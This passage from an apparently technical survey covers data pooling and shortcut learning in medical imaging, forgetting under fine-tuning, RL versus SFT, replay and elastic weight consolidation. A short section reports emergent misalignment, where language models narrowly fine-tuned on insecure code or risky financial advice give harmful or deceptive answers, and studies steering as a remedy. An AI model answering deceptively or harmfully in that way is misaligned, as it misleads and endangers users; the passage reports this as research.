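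They also found that networks could easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. A network given only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of an X-ray identified which of the four collections it came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Networks trained only to detect disease had features that separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data. The same features detected the disease with only 70–80% accuracy.

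The damage depended on the disease and on which collection the researchers added. For most diseases, the rarer the disease was in the added collection compared with the original, the worse the result. Adding the NIH's images did harm in 59% of cases, and adding MIMIC's did harm in 33%. Extra data almost always helped with enlarged hearts but rarely with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on clues about the hospital, but they note that differences in labelling could also contribute.

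### A lost ability or a badly placed cut-off?

The median worst-group accuracy in this study was only 36% for enlarged hearts and 16% for pneumonia, while tossing a coin would get about 50% in every group. The decision threshold is probably part of the reason. The networks had two outputs, and such a classifier normally reports the more probable answer, so its cut-off is 50%. At the NIH's pneumonia rate, an X-ray reaches a 50% probability of pneumonia only if its appearance is about 75 times as common with pneumonia as without it. A hospital looking for pneumonia would choose a much lower cut-off.

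The threshold may also explain some of the harm from adding data. In the shadow example, the pooled model detects disease in the lungs as well as before and only adjusts its answer to each hospital's disease rate. This has the same effect as using a stricter threshold for NIH images, so developers could undo it by choosing a separate threshold for each hospital. If the model has become worse at detecting disease in the lungs, no threshold will fix that. Either problem can lower worst-group accuracy at a single threshold, so that measure can't distinguish between them.

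AUC within a single hospital measures how well a model ranks that hospital's patients, and it does not depend on the cut-off. In Zech and colleagues' controlled experiment, making the hospital a stronger clue to pneumonia lowered AUC in Indiana, so the models had become worse at ranking patients there.

*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in breast screening. The researchers trained a classifier on screening images from Newfoundland and Labrador, where suspicious findings are rare. They then added biopsy-confirmed abnormal cases from a Chinese collection, from a collection of scanned films, or from both, and tested every version on the same Newfoundland images.

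| Training data | AUC on Newfoundland images | Suspicious images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% |
| With Chinese cases | 0.644 | 55% |
| With scanned films | 0.640 | 55% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% |

The researchers had prepared all the images in the same way, but a classifier trained on the same features could still identify which collection an image came from almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. Every outside image was abnormal, so in training a classifier could label these images correctly just by recognising that they came from outside. That did not help it classify Newfoundland's own cases.

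The labels also differed. A "suspicious" screening image was one that led doctors to recall the patient, whereas the outside cases had biopsy results and often showed obvious lesions. Each training batch also contained a fixed number of abnormal images, and the outside cases far outnumbered Newfoundland's, so the classifier was trained on the local cases less often. The experiment cannot show how much each of these causes lowered accuracy. It also used one network with frozen layers and retrained only the last step, so a fully retrained network might have performed better.

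Choosing a new threshold can leave most of the problem in place, even without pooling. Rahman and colleagues applied glaucoma networks to new image collections and reset each threshold using labels for 10% of the new images. The share of healthy eyes classified correctly rose from 51% to 67%, but the share of glaucoma cases detected fell from 73% to 61%. The average of the two rose only from 61.6% to 63.9%.

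### Equalising the disease rates

If different disease rates create the shortcut, making the rates equal should weaken it. Compton and colleagues did this by removing images without the disease from the collection with the lower rate, but this can discard much of the data. The NIH collection has 113,000 images, about 1,480 of them with pneumonia. Matching MIMIC's rate of 6.82% would leave about 21,700 images, so the developers would lose more than 80% of the collection.

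Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had done harm, but the balanced mixture beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it removed useful data. The paper's figures imply that adding a hospital did harm in 21 of the 108 cases after balancing, down from 47.

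Equal disease rates across hospitals remove the overall link between hospital and disease, but a link can remain among images that look alike. For example, a faint shadow may be stronger evidence of disease on a sharp scanner than on a blurry one. The researchers did not test reweighting, which would have kept every image, and they chose when to stop training using an overall score that ignored the hospital groups. Changing either choice might have improved the pooled models.

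### When variety helps

Pooling data can still produce a better model. In Zech and colleagues' original experiment, the model trained on data from both hospitals did better in Indiana than either model trained on data from only one.

Developers often don't know which of their data sources most resembles the place where they will use the model. When Rahman and colleagues trained on two glaucoma collections and tested on a third, the average AUC was 0.695. Training on only the better of the two sources gave 0.743, and training on only the worse gave about 0.66. Pooling therefore protected against choosing the worse source but was less accurate than using the better one, which developers can't identify without labels from the new place.

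The effect of adding data also depends on how the data represent each case. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) pooled seven sets of intensive-care records and found that models given the records as text gained more consistently than models given codes. This may be because two hospitals can use different codes for the same blood test but describe it in similar words. *BiomechGPT* (2025) reports that adding single-camera recordings of patients' movements to multi-camera ones strongly improved performance on three of ten clinical tasks and left the others roughly unchanged.

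Language models provide the largest experiments on mixing sources, because developers can treat each language as a source. Researchers have long worried about a "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages makes a model of fixed size worse at each one. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They described the loss on a language as

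L = L_∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text per language, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the middle term by about 16%, because the languages compete for the model's capacity. It lowers the last term by about 5%, because they also help each other. By the researchers' estimate, developers could avoid any loss by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much text in total, which is about 32% less text per language.

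Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found less harm in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. English always supplied 40 billion, and they spread the rest over 25 to 400 languages. When each language kept its natural share of the text, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they sampled rare languages more heavily, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, which they attribute partly to noisier text.

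The two results are compatible. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, whereas most of the extra languages in the natural mixture are rare and so contribute little text. Foroutan and colleagues also compared adding data with replacing it, using 30 languages. When they fixed the total amount of text, raising English above about 40% eventually lowered performance on the other languages. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English, performance on those languages hardly fell, even with English at 60%.

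Larger models and more text can therefore reduce the accuracy lost when varied sources are added, although these models are all far smaller than today's leading ones. The result may not carry over to hospital data, because a language model can safely use its knowledge of which source a text came from. Finnish text will continue to contain Finnish words, but how often a scanner's images show pneumonia can change as soon as the scanner moves to another ward.

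### Checks before adding a source

Before pooling any data, the hospital should set aside test images from every source on which it will use the classifier, and report the results separately by source and diagnosis. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for measuring differences between datasets, warns that ignoring those differences in multi-site training can hide weak results at particular sites.

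The labels need checking next. Having the same radiologists label a sample from both sources would reveal whether the sources define pneumonia differently. Another quick check is to train and test a small model on the new source alone, which would expose a collection like G1020.

The hospital should also compare how common each diagnosis is in the two sources. Doctors may mostly photograph the X-rays of patients who worry them. If 30% of the photographs and 5% of the originals show pneumonia, the odds of pneumonia are about eight times as high in the photographs, and glare becomes a clue to pneumonia. Photographing a random sample of the X-rays already in the training set would avoid this, because both formats would then have about the same disease rate. The existing labels would also still apply.

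A distance score can help choose between candidate hospitals, but a large distance is no reason to reject the photographs. The photographs are easy to tell from originals, but they are the images the hospital wants the classifier to learn.

The most direct check is to train the classifier several times with the new source and several times without it, then compare the results on the reserved test images. AUC within each source shows whether the classifier has become better or worse at ranking patients, and accuracy at the intended cut-off shows how often doctors would get a correct result. Training another version on a pooled set cut to the size of the original training set separates the effect of more varied data from that of more data. If the pooled classifier is better on photographs and worse on originals, the hospital has to decide how much accuracy on originals it will give up.

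## What further training on new data does to a deployed model

The hospital can fine-tune its existing classifier on the phone photographs alone instead of training a new one from scratch. This needs far less computing, and may be the only option if a company built the classifier and kept the training data. But the classifier uses the same parameters for photographs and digital originals. Because the new training set contains no originals, the classifier's answers on them can get worse without raising the training loss. *Forgetting* is a decline in performance on old data caused by training on new data.

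### Why a new example changes an old answer

A model with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. Suppose the model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and both weights are 1. For the old input (1, 1) it gives 2, which is correct. The developers then train it on one new example, the input (1, 0), for which it gives 1 but the correct answer is 3.

Let w be the list of weights, x′ the new input, y′ its correct answer and η the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each step. With squared error as the loss, one step of gradient descent is

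w ← w − η (w·x′ − y′) x′

Each weight changes in proportion to the input it multiplies. The second input is 0, so the second weight stays at 1, while the first rises to 3. With weights (3, 1), the model gives the correct output for the new example, but it now gives 4 for the old input.

The model can fit both examples with the weights (3, −1), since 3 − 1 = 2. But any weights (3, b) fit the new example. Only the old example requires b to be −1, and it is no longer in the training data. Gradient descent therefore goes to (3, 1), the solution nearest its starting point. Training on the two examples together would reach (3, −1).

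For any old input x, one step changes the model's output by

−η (w·x′ − y′) (x·x′)

The last factor measures how much the old and new inputs overlap. For (1, 1) and (1, 0) it is 1, so the old answer rises as fast as the new one. An old input of (0, 1) doesn't overlap with the new one, so its answer would stay the same. In a deep network, the same formula holds approximately for a small step if we replace each input with a list of how strongly the output for that input responds to each parameter. Overlap helps when both inputs need the same correction, as a chest X-ray and a photograph of it often do, but does damage when they need different corrections.

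Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called the problem "catastrophic interference" in 1989. According to *CapTrack* (2026), later researchers mostly studied it by training networks on a sequence of tasks, and most work on language models has tested only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in use.

### How much language models forget

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers train a language model to reproduce a given response to each prompt. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used SFT on general-knowledge questions, with responses from a larger model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports the effect of training on medical exam questions, and *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports the effect of training on LIMO, a set of mathematics problems. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues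 (2026) trained an image-reading model on five tasks in turn, from medical pictures to financial charts.

| Study | Model | New training data | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | General-knowledge questions | 38.5 points on average across other tasks, including mathematics and safety |
| *Continual Safety Alignment* | Qwen3 | Medical exam questions | 32.5 points on school mathematics |
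| *SAE as a Crystal Ball* | Llama 3 8B | LIMO | 12.0% on engineering questions, 0.1% on business questions |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | Five image tasks in turn | 14.6 points on average across general image benchmarks |

Llama 3.1 8B gained only 11.1 points on the general-knowledge questions themselves. Further training also often makes a model worse at following instructions. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised the share of correct mathematics answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the requested format.

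Models that developers have released show less damage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models before and after a stage of further training. It found low to moderate forgetting in most cases, with the largest losses often on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less.

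The researchers counted individual questions, because a steady average can hide changed answers, as it does with prompt formats. They then subtracted the changes they expected from guessing. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of four-option questions both before and after training, but the questions it used to get right and now gets wrong make up 10% of the test. The researchers' method treats 6.7% of the original answers as lucky guesses and subtracts 1.3 points from the 10. This correction is probably too small. If the model guessed again on those lucky questions, it would get three quarters of them wrong, which is 5 points. The models also chose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model would have given some different answers the second time.

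*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained on newer text. Average scores on older true-or-false questions held steady or rose for five of six models, but even the models that learned most got 9–16% of the questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. Some of those earlier correct answers were presumably lucky guesses too, since guessing is right half the time on such questions.

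Studies disagree about how much models forget partly because they use different training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) criticises some earlier studies for using one fixed recipe, or for picking the learning rate that scored best on the new task. It cites Jiacheng Lin and colleagues (2026), who found that smaller learning rates reduced the damage while reaching comparable scores on the new task. Chen and colleagues found a harsher trade-off. In their comparison, a learning rate ten times smaller reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same score on the new task even with five times as many passes through the data. Because the 38.5-point loss was measured with only one recipe, it is a poor estimate of how much forgetting fine-tuning must cause.

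*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports that eight models trained further on clinical text lost no performance on general German benchmarks. Those models had also been merged, which blends two sets of weights, so the result does not show the effect of the training alone.

### Erased, or no longer elicited?

A lower score does not prove that the model has lost the ability. When Harmon and colleagues looked at wrong answers by hand, they found that a model further trained on program code might answer "Who was the president of the US?" and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to extract. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

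Zheng, Cai and colleagues argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) that such cases are common. They call a drop in performance *spurious forgetting* if the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. One sign is that a little training on a few old examples restores performance much faster than learning the material anew would.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, 2026) found a case in which the old knowledge came back without any old examples. They trained a small language model on invented biographies, with sentences such as "The hometown of [name] is [city]". They split the possible answers into two halves, using the first for people in group A and the second for people in group B. Once the model knew all the facts, the researchers fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second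 half.

Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones. As training continued on the same new facts, recall partly recovered, then slowly declined. Group A never reappeared in training, so the model must have still stored its facts when recall collapsed.

The collapse happens because all questions about hometowns look alike, so each new example pushes the model's answers to all of them towards the new cities. Suppose that for one person in group A, the model gives the correct city, Boston, a score of 5 and every city in the second half a score of 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to all the second-half cities, they reach 6 and the model picks one of them, although Boston still scores higher than the other cities in its own half. Subtracting the 4 would restore the right answer. Similarly, when Palit and colleagues removed the average change in scores, the collapse disappeared.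 Only the slow decline remained, which came from changes specific to each fact.

The shift reverses because the network rescales its internal signals to a fixed size, so a large common shift makes the part of the signal that identifies each person smaller. This does little harm while the model is only learning which half the new answers come from. But to give each new person the right city, the model needs that part to be larger again, so further training shrinks the shift.

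The team then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, and tracked its recall of facts it had answered correctly before. Recall collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages. It did not recover when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, probably because the type of product is a clue to its maker, so the shift stayed useful. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The experiment used one fairly small model, and the researchers expect spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data.

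So forgetting can combine a temporary loss of access with a slower loss of the facts themselves. Either can give a doctor the wrong answer, but the repair depends on which has occurred. If a fine-tuned X-ray classifier does badly on originals but still extracts the right features from them, retraining only its final layer may be enough.

### Distorted features

Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy on data that was in neither the old nor the new training set. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a new final layer. Full fine-tuning did better on new cases from the fine-tuning distribution, but could do worse when the test data differed greatly from the fine-tuning data.

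For example, suppose a model computes a feature, g₁x₁ + g₂x₂, and multiplies it by a final weight h. The same shadow produces the input (1, 0) when photographed with one phone and (0, 1) with another. Earlier training has set g₁ and g₂ to 1, so the feature equals 1 for both phones. The new task requires an output of 4 for both, and h starts at 1. The hospital's labelled photographs all come from the first phone.

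If the developers train only h, it rises to 4, and the model is right for both phones. If they train everything, h and g₁ rise equally to 2, where training stops because 2 × 2 = 4. The second phone's input was always 0 during this training, so g₂ stays at 1. The model therefore gives 2 × 1 = 2 for the second phone, half the right answer, although its training error is zero.

Kumar and colleagues proved that this kind of distortion occurs even with an extremely small learning rate. They found that training the final layer first, and then all the layers, gave better accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. In the example, h would reach 4 in the first stage, leaving no error to distort g₁. Zheng and colleagues later reported that freezing a language model's lowest layers gave large improvements in four continual-learning settings. Their result concerns old tasks rather than shifted data,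 but it also suggests that changes to early layers cause much of the harm.

### Networks that stop learning

A hospital that repeatedly fine-tunes its classifier may also find that the network becomes less able to learn from new data, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of work that Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, tested this with thousands of successive image-recognition tasks built from ImageNet. Standard networks became worse at learning the new tasks, sometimes severely.

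One possible cause is that some units stop responding. A unit that computes max(0, x − 2) outputs zero for every x between 0 and 1. Small changes to its weights leave the output at zero, so gradient descent does not adjust them and the unit stays inactive on such data. If each round of training disables a few units, fewer remain to learn the next task. The causes are still under debate, and *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the problem to the curvature of the loss instead.

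Two other results fit the idea that the form of the units matters. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same decline in two standard algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, and reduced it with units that pass on both the positive and the negative part of a signal, so that one part always responds. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that networks made only of linear layers do not lose plasticity, but such networks can learn only straight-line relationships, so they cannot replace an image classifier.

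It is unclear how soon this would affect a model that its owners update once or twice a year, since the main experiment involved thousands of tasks. A language model can reach a related limit sooner. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model that had already used most of its capacity could learn new information only by overwriting old information, whereas one with spare capacity could avoid nearly all forgetting with suitable training.

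### New facts and false statements

Developers may want to fine-tune a language model to teach it new facts, such as the names of drugs approved since its original training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested whether this would make a model give more false answers to questions it had to answer from memory. They varied the share of fine-tuning examples whose answers the model did not already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the others, and as it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion.

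Stopping the training early would avoid much of this harm, but the model would learn few of the new facts. A common explanation for the harm is that examples containing new facts train the model to state things that its existing knowledge does not support, and that it then does the same when answering other questions.

Later work points to interference as well. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on new invented people quickly lowered its recall of the people in its earlier training data, while it learned the new ones slowly. Mixing in old examples helped only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. For example, a model fine-tuned on new drugs might name one of them when asked about an old one. The common shift in Palit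 and colleagues' experiments would produce this kind of error, although they studied lost facts rather than false statements in general.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

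Others have since found the effect with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers then tried *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's internal signals while it writes. They used a direction associated with honesty, which they had derived from the original model. Steering raised the honesty score to between 75% and 79%, above the original model's, and lowered the misaligned rate to between 21% and 24%, about half the rate before steering. Because the direction still worked after fine-tuning, the model's internal representation of honesty had survived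 at least in part.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning varied widely between test questions. A model's internal signals on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. Training moved those signals in similar directions for the narrow training prompts and the unrelated test questions, much as overlap between the two would suggest. The team also tried other training schedules, but found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned.

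This evidence shows that testing a model only on the new subject can miss a serious change. Most of it comes from training on harmful data, so it does not suggest that ordinary hospital records would make a model deceptive.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a language model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the responses that scored well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with different settings. When RL and SFT versions scored equally on the new task, the RL versions had kept nearly all of their performance on older benchmarks, while the SFT versions had lost much of theirs. They found the same pattern in a robot-control model.

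Chen and colleagues found a similar gap. Across two models and three training tasks, SFT lowered scores on other tasks by 5.6 to 38.5 points. GRPO, a common RL method, lowered them by 3.4 points in one case and by at most 0.2 in the others. GRPO improved instruction following less than SFT did, but improved arithmetic puzzle solving much more.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its old behaviour. They measure this on prompts from the new task with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

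KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln( π₀(y) / π(y) )

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of response y before and after training.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual wording 60% of the time, correctly in the hospital's preferred wording 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. RL that rewards any correct answer might cut wrong answers to 1% and keep the two wordings in their old ratio of 6 to 1. The divergence is then about 0.8. SFT on examples in the hospital's wording might raise that wording to 98%, leaving 1% for the model's usual wording and 1% for wrong answers. The error rate is the same, but the divergence is about 3.2 because the model has also almost stopped using its usual wording.

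The researchers tested this in a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothing it lost. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34–58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. The strongest evidence came from SFT on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, which caused less forgetting than RL. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

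Several later results fit this account. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that SFT on only correct answers can still cause forgetting if training also fits their style. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on examples written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, whose own responses were presumably closer to those examples. That second Qwen model even scored higher than the models trained with RL on one set of difficult science questions.

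But Chen and colleagues found that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold, although they agree that training on the model's own current responses is what protects the model from forgetting. Harmon and colleagues saw similar amounts of forgetting after SFT and RL in released reasoning models. Those models differed in many ways besides the training method, so the comparison is less controlled than Shenfeld and colleagues'.

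Luo and colleagues more directly challenge the claim that RL causes minimal forgetting. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on their five image tasks in turn, testing each task immediately after training on it and all five again at the end. With GSPO, another RL method, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 55.9% between the two tests. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. On general image benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, the GSPO version 50.9% and the SFT version 44.9%. RL still did less damage than SFT, but its 14-point fall across the sequence is too large to call minimal.

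They also question whether divergence on the new task is the right thing to measure. A model can stay close to its old behaviour on new prompts while drifting on old ones. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

B √(HK / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens and K is the average divergence per token on the old task. This bound is loose. With rewards from 0 to 1, responses of up to 1,000 tokens and a divergence of only 0.0001 per token, it still allows a loss of 22 percentage points. Computing K also requires prompts from the old task, which developers may not have, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' measure needs only the new ones.

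RL would probably offer the hospital's X-ray classifier little protection. A language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, some closer to its old behaviour than others. But if each photograph has only one correct label, all perfectly accurate and confident classifiers give the same outputs on the photographs, so RL cannot find one that stays closer to the old behaviour.

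## Ways of adding data with less damage

A hospital that wants its X-ray classifier to read phone photographs of X-rays can let training change all of the classifier's weights or only some of them. The more the weights can change, the more the classifier can learn from the photographs, but the more accuracy it may lose on digital originals. Most methods for limiting that loss either keep old examples in the training data or restrict which weights can change. Developers of systems built on language models can also leave the weights unchanged and put the new information in the prompt.

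### Retraining on everything

In full retraining, developers train a new model from scratch on the old and new data together. This avoids forgetting, though combining the data can still lower accuracy if the sources conflict. Researchers therefore compare methods that use less compute against full retraining. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) call it an upper bound on performance and try to match it with less compute.

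Full retraining takes more compute as the archive grows. If a hospital collects the same amount of data every year and retrains on all of it each time, the tenth round takes 10 times as much compute as the first, and the ten rounds together take 55 times as much as the first. Training only on each year's new data would take 10 times as much as the first round in total.

Retraining on all the old and new data is sometimes impossible. The hospital may have deleted old X-rays, a research licence may not cover a commercial product, or the company that built the classifier may be unable to share the patient images it used. The hospital then cannot measure how far another method falls short of full retraining. If it had to delete the images because patients withdrew consent, fine-tuning the old classifier may also be unacceptable, since its weights still reflect those images.

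### Replay

*Replay* mixes old examples into the new training data. Suppose the hospital has 3,000 labelled photographs and an archive of 100,000 originals. It fills each training batch with 24 photographs and 8 random originals. One pass through the photographs takes 125 batches and uses 1,000 originals.

Each step follows the average gradient of its batch, so the originals in the batch counteract changes that would raise the loss on them. In the earlier example with two weights, keeping the old case in the training data lets the model fit both cases. But replay protects performance only on the kinds of images it includes. If 5% of the archive comes from portable machines, a random sample of 1,000 originals contains only about 50 portable X-rays, so the hospital may want to include more portable X-rays.

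Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much replay a language model needs. They trained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and then on 200 billion tokens of German web text. Each replayed English token replaced a German one, so every update used the same amount of compute.

| Share of old text in the update | Loss on old text | Loss on German |
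|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Full retraining on both | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Before the update, the model's loss on the old text was 2.17, equivalent to choosing between about 9 equally likely tokens. Without replay, the equivalent number of tokens rose to 35. Using 1% replay prevented about half of the increase in loss and hardly affected how well the model learned German.

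With 25% replay, the average of the losses on the old text and on German equalled that of full retraining, and the update used 200 billion tokens instead of 500 billion. The updated model was slightly worse than the retrained one on the old text and slightly better on German. With 50% replay it was better on both, so full retraining does not always give the best result.

A smaller shift in the data needs less replay. When the new data were a more recent English collection, 5% replay was enough to bring average loss within 0.02 of full retraining, for both this model and one with 10 billion parameters. But these losses are averaged over broad text, so they may not reveal that a model has forgotten particular facts. In the experiments on invented people described earlier, mixing in old examples only partly prevented such forgetting.

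### How fast to train, and how often

The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. Developers of language models usually raise it quickly to a peak and then lower it along a cosine curve:

η = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πs)

Here s runs from 0 to 1 as training proceeds, so the rate falls from η_max to η_min. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, it fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003. A model that continued at the low final rate forgot least, but it also learned the least German. Raising the rate to its old peak and lowering it again made the model learn much more but also forget more, so the researchers combined this schedule with replay. How gradually they raised the rate made no lasting difference.

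This advice suits one large update. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated frequent small updates, using 114 snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first snapshot and updated it on each of the others in turn. The best peak learning rate for these updates was a thirtieth of the original. Higher rates made every measure worse, probably because each update was so small. A few thousand photographs are also a small update, so the hospital should probably start with a low rate.

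The table shows how much higher the loss of these models was than that of a single model trained from scratch on all the snapshots. A gap can be negative because the single model saw half as many tokens in total.

| Method | Gap on older snapshots | Gap on the current snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Replay, half of each update | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Replay, equal share for every snapshot | 0.001 | 0.044 |
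| Elastic weight consolidation (explained below) | 0.055 | 0.011 |

Giving every snapshot an equal share of the training text best preserved performance on old data, but it left the current snapshot with less than 1% of the text by the last update. Always reserving half the text for the current snapshot was a better compromise.

Li and colleagues updated one model repeatedly, drawing a fixed half of each update's training tokens from older data and lowering the peak learning rate from one update to the next. The model did about as well on old web text as a series of seven models retrained roughly every two years, and better on current text. Reusing one model took 440 billion tokens, while the seven models took 1,160 billion in total. With the same number of tokens, a model trained from scratch on all the data so far still did better.

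Replay can also preserve things a model should forget. It improved the models' predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library with roots in 1995, but worsened them for PyTorch, which appeared in 2016. Many of the replayed pages were older than PyTorch and took the place of newer pages in training. Similarly, if a hospital's radiologists have changed their definition of pneumonia, replaying old labels teaches the model the old definition.

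*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares replay with a larger model as uses of extra computing. The researchers trained models of up to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. They kept all the new text and added old text to it. If a share α of each batch is old, the computing needed per new token rises by a factor of 1/(1 − α), which is 1.33 for 25% replay and 2 for 50%. They found that 25% replay was a better use of computing than a larger model, but that going from 25% to 50% was not.

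The researchers also tested Reptile, a method that adds almost no overhead. After every 500 batches, it moves the weights back nine tenths of the way to where they were before those batches. In theory, this favours changes that help several batches at once. With 25% replay and Reptile, the 6-billion-parameter model averaged 76.8 on three benchmarks, against 72.6 for a model trained on all three languages together. The researchers had not expected this result. The benchmarks consist of commonsense and medical questions, so they are weak evidence of how well the model retained each language.

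### Penalties on changing important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) tries to protect old abilities without replaying old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), where they compare it to a spring that ties each weight to its old value. Important weights get stiffer springs. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the training loss as

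L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value after the old training. Squaring the difference penalises large changes much more than small ones. F_i, the weight's *Fisher information*, measures how strongly the model's predictions on old data respond to changes in that weight. The setting λ controls how much keeping old abilities matters relative to learning new ones.

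Developers estimate F_i by running old examples through the trained model, calculating how the log-probability of each answer would change with each weight, and averaging the squares. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, 200 images were enough for a stable estimate on CIFAR-10. Once they have these values, EWC requires only the old weights and their F values, so a company could give a hospital both without sharing any X-rays. *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021) uses the penalty to extend a medical model from one dataset to another.

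The two-weight example shows a weakness of the method. Both weights start at 1, and the old input (1, 1) should give 2. The new input (1, 0) should give 3. Each weight affects the old output equally, so F is 1 for both. With λ = 1, the training loss becomes

½ (w₁ − 3)² + ½ (w₁ − 1)² + ½ (w₂ − 1)²

This is smallest at (2, 1), where the model gives 2 for the new input and 3 for the old one, so both answers are wrong by 1. The weights (3, −1) would get both right, but EWC penalises them heavily because it penalises each weight's change separately, without accounting for how a rise in one weight can cancel a fall in the other.

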